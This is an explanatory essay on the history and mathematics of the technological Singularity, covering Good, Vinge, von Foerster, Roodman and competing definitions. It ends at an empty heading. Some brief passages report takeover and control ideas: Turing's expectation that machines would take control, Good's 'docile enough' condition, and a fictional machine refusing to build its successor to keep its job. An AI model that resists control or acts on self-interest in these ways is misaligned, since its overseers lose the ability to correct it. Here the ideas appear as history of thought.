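# The Singularity as a break in history: peer intelligence, the limits of prediction and the post-Singularity era

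## How the idea of the Singularity arose

The Singularity is a supposed turning point in history at which minds more capable than human ones emerge and begin to drive events. In most accounts the new minds are machines, but some also include people with enhanced brains. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the idea its best-known form in the 1980s and 1990s. He claimed that intelligence greater than ours is possible and may arrive within decades, and that people living before the transition cannot foresee, and perhaps could not understand, the world that comes after it. The capital letter distinguishes the historical event from the singularities of mathematics and physics, from which Vinge borrowed the word.

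Others had written about the idea before Vinge. In 1958 a mathematician used the word "singularity" for a limit that accelerating technical change seemed to be approaching. In 1965 a statistician described the mechanism in an argument about machines that design machines.

### Von Neumann and the pace of progress

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. *John von Neumann* (1958), a long memoir by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, recalls in one sentence a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

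That sentence is the whole report. Ulam is paraphrasing, gives no date, and does not separate von Neumann's remarks from his own. The sentence follows a different worry of von Neumann's, that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science and turn to other things. Ulam does not mention thinking machines in it, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata. The sentence is about whether a way of life can continue, and it leaves open whether anyone could foresee what would replace that way of life.

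### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1951, Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists the remark in a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, later proposed a mechanism to explain why machines would overtake humans so quickly.

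Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then takes only a few steps:

1. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities of human beings.
2. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses people at all such activities, so it is a better designer of machines than any person.
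3. It could therefore design even better machines, and they in turn could design better ones still.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Later writers have worried about this condition much more than he did.

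Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is more than his definition supports. The definition guarantees that the machine designs better than people do, but not that it can design something better than itself, or that each generation will find the next improvement as easy as the last. Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the world would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful". He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, and the 1965 argument depends on that bet.

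The argument also requires a first ultraintelligent machine. In the 1962 essay, Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably go on to build one with the intelligence of a human baby, and a further small percentage increase in spending would produce a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before.

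By 1965, B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because it is easier to produce a human brain by having a child. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. Machines would then remain at human level only briefly. Good did not explain how he arrived at the factor of two. His underlying assumption that the step from human to superhuman intelligence is small passed into Vinge's argument almost unchanged.

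Another objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that a selfish machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

He was less sure that all this would be welcome. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that this value could be positive or negative. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

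The ultraintelligent machine did not arrive when Good expected. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. He said very little about what would come afterwards. He wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and he declined to guess the principles on which ultraintelligent machines would design their successors. Both remarks point towards Vinge's second claim, about knowledge, but Good made them in passing and built no argument on them.

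### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge later said that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in a piece of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the central passage as its earliest example of "singularity" in this sense. Vinge wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a singularity as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He expected the world beyond it to be past human understanding.

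Vinge drew his evidence in that passage from his own trade, science fiction. He believed the prospect already troubled a number of science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. The claim that we cannot foresee the future beyond the Singularity therefore began, in part, as a problem in writing fiction. Vinge could extrapolate the technology, but doing so soon led him to characters he did not know how to write.

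Ten years later he made the case at length, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. In the abstract of his paper, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, announced that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four ways in which it might happen:

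- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between computers and their users might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge also expected the event because there were several routes to it, so if one failed, the others would remain open. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and he based his dates on its steady improvement over the preceding decades. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising such things within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed dates, writing that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". The event did not occur before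 2005, and 2030 is still to come.

Vinge started from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that when minds greater than human ones drive progress, it will speed up, and they will create still greater minds at shorter and shorter intervals. He compared this with the earlier shift from evolution to human thought. Natural selection solves problems by trial in the world over many generations, while people can run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He called the event a singularity because it is a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

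For that last step, Vinge needed the new minds to differ from human minds in kind, not just in speed. If progress merely accelerated, the future that people already expect would arrive early, and their models of it might still work. He therefore distinguished "strong superhumanity", a mind better than a human's in quality, from the "weak" sort, a human-equivalent mind running fast. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what the strong sort would be like.

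Vinge did not treat the Singularity as certain. Single nerve cells might do far more computing than most researchers believed, or the philosophers who denied that machines can think might be right. In that case, hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further, and people would live in a golden age that was also the end of progress. But he thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would. Every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

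Vinge quoted both of his predecessors in the essay and explained how he differed from each. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good saw the machine as an invention, the last one people would need to make, and one that with luck would be docile. Vinge replied that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

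Vinge disagreed with von Neumann about the cause. He read Ulam's sentence to mean that von Neumann was thinking of normal progress that had become very fast. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence "is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. A century of very rapid invention by ordinary human beings could therefore be a singularity in the version in Ulam's memoir, but not in Vinge's. Vinge's condition would be met without thinking machines if biologists raised the human intellect well beyond its present limits, even if the world changed slowly at first.

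The change of cause also gave Vinge a reason why the future would be unknowable. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he credited von Neumann with the idea that progress would make the situation unknowable, though this is somewhat stronger than Ulam's sentence. Vinge's own reason was that the creative impetus would no longer come from human beings, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". People can forecast human inventions, up to a point, because they know roughly what human inventors want and how they think. They would lack that knowledge of nonhuman inventors.

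Vinge did not always qualify his claim with "in some sense". His boldest wording appears in *Singular Visionary* (1995), an interview with Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired* magazine. Vinge told Kelly that his vision of the future was very narrow. He said that if people make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to smarter machines, and that is the end of the human era. He called this a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He also said that it should happen within fifty years if his ideas were true, a later deadline than the 2030 in his essay.

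### The 1998 symposium

By the late 1990s the idea had a following, mostly among technologists and science fiction readers, but very little organised criticism. The economist Robin Hanson tried to provide some. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) observed that people had held thousands of conversations about the Singularity but rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment in writing. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks that September, anyone could join the argument on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

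Hanson was one of the thirteen. The others included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and two younger writers, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did much to shape the debate about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Good was invited but did not comment.

Most of the commentators shared Vinge's hopes for technology, and this affected which of his claims they disputed. Vinge noted that in earlier conversations, people had usually objected that nobody could build a human-equivalent mind. The commentators objected most often to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. A few doubted other steps in the argument. Max More, for example, found human-level AI fairly plausible but the further move to superintelligence much less so, whereas Good and Vinge had both taken for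 granted that this move would be small.

In reply, Vinge reduced his idea to two points: that the creation of superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and that such intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Both claims are weaker than his earlier ones. In 1993 he predicted that the means of creating superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years; now he said its creation was plausible, on a condition. The second claim changed more. "Completely unknowable" ruled out any knowledge of what comes after, whereas "qualitatively less understandable" means that people would find the advances of a superhuman world harder to follow than any earlier ones, and harder in a new way. Someone can accept this and still expect to know some things about such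 a world, as Vinge did in the same set of replies. He told Damien Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers, though such feats no longer seemed to him starkly impossible.

Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, so the gap between it and a superhuman mind is not like the gap between a goldfish and a person. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. He called the mild form of his own claim "still very credible" and said that his intuition continued to favour the strong form, although over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, close to Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

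He sometimes kept to the comparison in later statements. Seven years after the symposium, in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computing professionals that what comes after the Singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than previous technological advances". He presented the Singularity as one of four scenarios for the future of computing, and the most likely of those that did not end in disaster.

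## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or equation stops giving an ordinary answer. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Physicists use the word for places where one of their theories fails in a similar way, especially the centre of a black hole. Writers on the Singularity took the growth curve that reaches infinity on a particular date from mathematics, and the black hole, to which Vinge compared the transition in 1983, from physics.

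### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Fast growth is not enough to produce a singularity. Suppose that a quantity x grows at a constant percentage rate k, like money in a savings account:

dx/dt = kx

The solution is exponential growth, x = x₀·exp(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. At 2% a year, x doubles about every 35 years. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on any given date.

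Now suppose that the growth rate itself rises as x rises:

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε)

Here ε is any positive number, and the growth rate is kx^ε instead of k. To solve the equation, put everything containing x on one side, which gives x^−(1+ε) dx = k dt, and integrate from the start to time t. The result is

x^(−ε) = x₀^(−ε) − εkt

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at time

T = 1/(ε·k·x₀^ε)

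The left-hand side is 1 divided by x^ε, so it can reach zero only if x becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up.

Since k·x₀^ε is the initial growth rate, T = 1/(ε × initial growth rate). With ε = 1 and initial growth of 2% a year, the blow-up comes after 50 years. The quantity doubles in the first 25 years, doubles again in the next 12½, and again in the next 6¼. Over the same 50 years, constant growth of 2% would multiply it by only 2.7. A smaller ε delays the blow-up but does not prevent it. With ε = 0.1, it comes after 500 years.

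A series of doublings shows the same thing without calculus. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next half a year and so on, the times add up to four years: 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4. After ten doublings, the quantity is 1,024 times its original size and about a day and a half remains. After twenty, it is about a million times its original size and about two minutes remain.

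Shorter and shorter intervals between advances do not guarantee a literal singularity, although Good's machines that design better machines and Vinge's greater minds arriving ever more quickly both suggest one. Suppose a quantity doubles in 2 years, then in 1, then ⅔, then ½, then ⅖, with each doubling taking two years divided by its place in the series. Each doubling is faster than the last, but the total time grows without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) describes an economic model with the same property, in which population and technology can speed each other up forever without reaching a singularity. An argument for a literal singularity therefore has to show how quickly the intervals shrink, which neither Good nor Vinge tried to do.

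### The population formula of 1960

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Von Foerster and his colleagues expected this kind of growth because they supposed that communication makes human beings different from other species. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food and space. But people can form coalitions and pool what they know until they act almost as a single player against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The growth rate would then rise with the population, which is the condition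 for a blow-up.

To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. In the equation above, ε is about 1.01. Because the exponent 0.99 is so close to 1, the formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes roughly half the remaining time. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

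For the start of 1960, with 66.87 years to go, the formula gives 2.8 billion people, close to the real figure of roughly 3 billion. For the start of 2020, with 6.87 years to go, it gives 26.6 billion, more than three times the real population of about 7.8 billion. For the start of 2026, it gives over 200 billion. There were about 8.3 billion people in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

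The date has now passed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The fit had a margin of five and a half years either way, from 2021 to 2032. The formula fails even with that margin, because the population is far below the curve and falling further behind it.

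The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections remained fairly accurate until about 1993, halfway between publication and doomsday. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was above the projection at about that point. Yet the growth rate had peaked a quarter of a century earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since fallen by half, as Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

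Comparing growth rates as well as totals explains these facts. For 1968 the formula gives growth of only 1.7% a year. The real population was growing faster than that, so its total moved ahead of the formula's and stayed ahead until the 1990s. By 2020 the formula gave growth of 14% a year, while real growth was about 1%. The assumption that more people means faster growth had therefore failed well before the real total fell below the formula's.

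Von Foerster's forecast failed because people had fewer children. Cohen concluded that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to do so. The article did discuss control, however, and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. It calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value. The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half, although no one built such a mechanism.

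Von Foerster may well have expected something like this. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through his papers and found it hard to tell whether he meant the article as a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he defended the article seriously in print. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the article with him, is more definite in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. He says it was tongue-in-cheek and meant to show that a fixed formula is hopeless for a system that can adapt, and that people should curb population growth before finite resources curbed it for them.

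Two calculations in the article support this reading. According to one, population evidence from their own times would have let Charlemagne forecast doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The forecast was wrong even though, on this reckoning, it had become steadily more precise for over a thousand years.

In the other, they ran the curve backwards to the date at which the population was one person and got 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. This result shows that the formula, which relies on communication between people, does not apply to the remote past, before people existed. The infinite population in 2026 should likewise be read as a sign that the formula does not apply at that date.

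### Roodman's model of world output

Population stopped following the curve, but economic output has slowed less. Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, therefore applied the same idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series, whose early figures are educated guesses, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on about $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

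Von Foerster's curve is smooth, but real history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman's equation therefore adds a random shock at every moment, while keeping the term that makes growth rise with size. A computer can run the equation thousands of times and get a different history each time. In some, the economy takes off thousands of years early, and in others it has still not taken off by the year 5000. Roodman hoped the randomness would make a blow-up possible instead of inevitable.

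It did not. His preferred version estimates ε at 0.55 and gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Starting from 2019 output, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Other choices of data move the median to between 2041 and 2060. When he fitted the model to population alone, using data that now included the fall in fertility, the median was 2175, almost 150 years later than von Foerster's date.

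The formula for T allows a rough check: without the shocks, a blow-up 28 years after 2019 with ε = 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output had grown by only about 3.7% a year since 2000, doubling over that period. Roodman found the same weakness in his own tests. Growth since 1960 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts, while growth in the nineteenth century was faster than it predicts. The model fits twelve thousand years of history well overall, but it fits the last two hundred years worst, and they matter most for a forecast of the next thirty.

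Roodman did not predict infinite output in 2047. He took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, and suggested three things that it might be:

- The equation treats growth as an unbroken flow, in which every gain is reinvested at once. That may be near enough the truth when the economy grows by 1% a year, but not at 1% an hour. With this corrected, output would still become "stupendously big", though not infinite.
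- People in the model save and invest by fixed rules. Real people would see enormous changes coming and adjust.
- Production uses up energy and natural resources, which are limited. When Roodman let economic activity wear down the stock of resources in a related model, output began to explode and then collapsed to zero.

Roodman argues that a model should not be ignored just because it produces an impossible result, since the standard economic models are less secure than they look. They produce steady growth only if the economist assumes a steady rate. When growth in each input can speed up growth in the others, steady growth almost never appears. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could boom or collapse, and he thinks artificial intelligence is the most likely cause of a boom. His argument is a reason to take seriously the possibility of very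 large changes this century, but it gives little evidence about when they would come and none about whether anyone could understand them.

### Singularities and event horizons

Vinge took his image of the Singularity from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A black hole has both a singularity and an event horizon, and the difference between them matters for his argument.

A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can escape, not even light, so someone who stays outside never receives a signal from inside. But general relativity still works at the horizon, and travellers may cross it without anything happening to them. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has about four million times the mass of the Sun, and its horizon is about 12 million kilometres from its centre. An astronaut falling through it feet first would feel a difference in pull between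 head and feet of about a ten-thousandth of Earth's surface gravity, which is too little to notice.

The singularity lies deeper inside, and the astronaut would reach it in about a minute at most. The equations of general relativity give an infinite curvature of space and time there. Most physicists conclude that the theory no longer applies at that point, not that nature contains something infinite. They expect that a theory combining gravity with quantum mechanics would describe what really happens, but nobody has completed one.

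Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of the space around a mass contains a term that becomes infinite at the horizon, and for decades many physicists took this for a real singularity. By about 1960 they had understood that it came from the coordinates. Similarly, a traveller at the North Pole has no definite longitude because all the lines of longitude meet there, although the ice is ordinary. Better coordinates remove the infinity at the horizon but not the one at the centre. An infinity may therefore indicate a fault in the theory, or only an awkward choice of coordinates.

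In *Omni*, Vinge compared the coming transition to the space-time at the centre of a black hole, which is the singularity, but he called it impenetrable, which suggests the horizon. Even a horizon can be crossed from outside, though nothing can get back out. Present theory fails at a singularity, while a horizon stops signals from reaching anyone outside it. Combining the two makes the claim sound stronger than either idea alone, because it suggests a region that no theory can describe and no one can ever find out about.

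The event horizon adds little to the comparison with the future, because no signal reaches the present from any later date, whether in 2050 or next Tuesday. People can roughly predict next Tuesday because they have good models of how one week leads to another. If the Singularity is different, it must be because those models fail, and that failure corresponds to the singularity rather than the horizon. A horizon also doesn't hide everything. Astronomers outside a black hole can measure its mass and spin, and can predict how stars will orbit it, without knowing what happens at its centre.

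### What Vinge meant by the word

In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge agreed with Gregory Benford that Vinge's version of the Singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite. He told Peter McCluskey that the name's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion of infinity. He liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, though he saw that it had religious associations.

Damien Broderick listed several meanings of "singularity", including a prediction horizon (a date or event beyond which a given observer can no longer make useful forecasts). Vinge replied that this was part of what he meant by the metaphor. He had in mind a point at which a simple model stops working and people need "some more complicated description".

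Physicists and Roodman treat their infinities this way, and it is a sound use of the word "singularity". It is also a much weaker claim than saying that the future is unknowable, since a more complicated description, if one is needed, can presumably be found. At the end of the nineteenth century, classical physics implied that the light inside a hot oven should contain infinite energy. The actual energy is finite, and physicists replaced the theory with quantum mechanics, which gives the right amount. Likewise, demographers can describe the population of 2026 quite well by taking account of how many children people choose to have.

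The word "singularity" therefore supports the claim that forecasts based on past trends may fail when minds greater than human ones appear. Vinge needed a separate argument, about the minds themselves, to show that humans could make no better forecasts or could not understand the result.

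## Competing definitions of the Singularity

By 1998 people were using "the Singularity" for at least three different things. Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher, separated them in his comment for Hanson's symposium and gave each a name:

- Verticality: technological change becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: people create a superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: there is a point beyond which nobody living earlier can know what the world will be like.

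Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of the word's meaning. If Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability failed, one could say either that there was no Singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past one another.

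The choice of definition determines what a forecast can test. If Unpredictability is part of the definition, "nobody can foresee the world after the Singularity" is true whatever happens, and a correct forecast of a world run by superhuman machines would show only that the Singularity had not occurred. If Superintelligence alone defines the event, the same sentence is an empirical claim that a correct forecast could refute. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had built Unpredictability into the definition, because it tends to create "a mental block". Unpredictability is also a very strong claim, because it means that nothing can be known about the later world, and anyone who believed that would have no reason to try to make the transition go well.

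Rapid technological progress, superintelligence and unpredictability do not guarantee one another. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, in which machines build things molecule by molecule, but without superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but he would not call it a singularity because human engineers would still need years to design most of the complicated products. A superintelligence without nanotechnology might still change important features of the world in a very short time. The future could also be unpredictable without either technology, for instance in a world on the brink of nuclear war.

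### Sandberg's varieties and survey

In his comment for the same symposium, Damien Broderick reported another set of three definitions, by Anders Sandberg, a writer on the future of humanity. In a "transcension", people enhance themselves or move their minds into computers, and become something completely different and unknowable. An "inflexion point" is when progress stops accelerating and starts to slow. A "prediction horizon", in this version, is the point beyond which people living now can neither predict nor understand much of what happens.

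Sandberg considered transcension the most dangerous of these ideas. People who hold it often end a discussion by saying that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer may appeal to the will of God. Transcension implies a prediction horizon, but a horizon can also exist without transcension, because change may simply be too fast for people to predict.

The inflexion point has little in common with the other two. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from 2010, writes it as an equation for the growth of knowledge:

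X′ = r(K − X)X

Here X is what people know, K is everything there is to know, X′ is the speed at which knowledge grows, and r is a constant. While X is small, K − X is nearly equal to K, and knowledge grows almost exponentially. Growth slows as X approaches K because less remains to be discovered. It is fastest when X = K/2, where (K − X)X is largest. This definition places the Singularity at that point, when people know half of what can be known. It requires no superhuman mind, and anyone who knew r, K and the present value of X could forecast the whole curve. Yudkowsky (2007) complained that an old Extropian FAQ had defined the Singularity this way without explaining why the date would matter.

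The survey lists nine meanings: a prediction horizon, an inflexion point, accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and infinite progress in a finite time. Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who found the last plausible. Writers also differ on whether the event is fast or slow, and whether it happens to the whole economy or to one small group. In 1998, Benford pictured a very local version in which a fraction of humanity passes out of view and most other people barely notice.

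In one of Sandberg's models, machines overtake people without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X, while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y = a + bt, and reaches the human level at t = (X − a)/b. People may still experience this as a sudden leap, because they notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it. Suppose that everyone scores between 95 and 105 on some scale, and that machines start at zero and gain one point a year. Machines would score below everyone for the first 95 years, then pass through the whole human range in the next ten.

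### Yudkowsky's three schools

Sandberg traced the main groupings back to Bostrom, but the best-known version of them is Yudkowsky's. He sorted writers on the Singularity into three schools, and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim:

- Accelerating Change. The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Ray Kurzweil is the main advocate.
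- Event Horizon. The core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that smarter minds will make a future different in kind. The strong claim is that one would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do, so the future after them is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky names Vinge as its advocate.
- Intelligence Explosion. The core claim is that minds able to improve intelligence will use the gain to improve it further. The strong claim is that this runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and quickly produces superintelligence. Its advocates are Good and Yudkowsky himself.

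The chain reaction requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers k more, a single improvement leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ + … improvements. With k = 0.9, the total is 10 and the process dies out. With k = 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round alone adds about 117. A small difference in k therefore separates a modest benefit from an explosion, and Yudkowsky's essay gives no measurement of k.

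The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The Event Horizon school holds that nobody can make this forecast, because it would mean outguessing a superhuman mind. The Intelligence Explosion school holds that the forecast will greatly underestimate the pace of progress, because research will run at the speed of transistors once machines take it over from human brains.

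Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. Intelligence Explosion's prediction that intelligence will surge upwards until it meets physical limits is about the period after the first smarter-than-human mind. If that period is absolutely unpredictable, as Event Horizon claims, the prediction is unjustified. Popular accounts that take their date from Kurzweil and their unknowable future from Vinge have a similar problem. Yudkowsky calls such mixtures "Singularity paste".

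### Kurzweil, Chalmers and Wood

Kurzweil, an American inventor, defined the Singularity in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted by the futurist David Wood in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). This definition covers Verticality and its effect on people but leaves out superintelligence and unpredictability. Kurzweil did expect superintelligence, but he thought humans would share in it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Kurzweil expected human-level AI in about 2029 and the merging of people with computers in about 2045. Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

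People often justify 2045 as the date of the Singularity with a calculation about hardware. The computing power that $1,000 buys has grown exponentially since the 1960s, and if the trend continues, by about 2045 $1,000 will buy as much as all human brains have combined. Wood thinks the calculation is useful for getting people's attention but is a poor forecast. Transistors now shrink more slowly, and advances in software, such as the success of neural networks around 2012, do not follow a smooth curve. Even if the trend holds, the calculation only estimates when that much computing power will cost $1,000, and someone would still need to know what software to run on it.

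In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers used "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion and set out a three-premise argument for it. In his notation, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
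3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "soon after" to mean within decades, and "before long" and "before too long" to mean within centuries. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every line, so a war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop the process without refuting the argument.

He offered two reasons for the first premise. Blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The brain also appears to be a machine, so a detailed enough computer emulation of it should think as it does. The second premise requires that people build AI by a method they can extend. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot extend that method to produce superhuman children. Programmers can often get more from a program by improving its design or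 running it on better computers.

The third premise, which the forum LessWrong describes as a more general version of the second, repeats that step many times. For this, Chalmers needed each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence, which Good had taken for granted. But if a first gain of 10% led to a second of 5%, a third of 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started, which would be AI+ at best and far short of AI++. Chalmers's conclusion leaves open whether people could foresee what AI++ would do.

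Wood's own definition is the most demanding. He defines the Singularity as a radical discontinuity in human history that is triggered by AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans", lasts perhaps a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. He requires all four parts, and therefore everything on Bostrom's list.

Wood anticipates the complaint about the last part that people can hardly prepare urgently for something they cannot foresee. He compares the Singularity to a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive atom. Nobody can predict when the atom will decay, but the explosion will clearly be devastating. This comparison answers the complaint well, but it weakens the definition, because the devastation is the most important outcome and people can foresee it. Wood therefore needs to specify which outcomes are "practically impossible to foresee".

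### Three senses of "unknowable"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "unknowable", which covers three different limits on what a person can know, each depending on who that person is.

An event is unpredictable to people who cannot assign its possible outcomes probabilities that differ enough to be useful. A fair roulette wheel is unpredictable to gamblers, even though they understand it completely and can easily picture each result.

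Something is incomprehensible to people if they could not understand it even if someone explained it. A four-year-old whose mother is a tax lawyer cannot follow an explanation of her mother's job, but she may still predict with great confidence that her mother will leave for work at eight.

An experience or a way of life is unimaginable to people who cannot picture what it is like. Someone blind from birth can master the physics of light and predict which lamp sighted people will call red, but still be unable to picture the color.

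These examples show that an argument for one limit does not establish the others, yet writers on the Singularity have moved freely among them. Good wrote that society would change in an "unimaginable" way. Vinge was writing about prediction when he said that our models must be discarded, and about comprehension when he wrote in *Omni* that he expected a world past human understanding. His 1998 phrase "qualitatively less understandable" also concerns comprehension.

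### Four test cases

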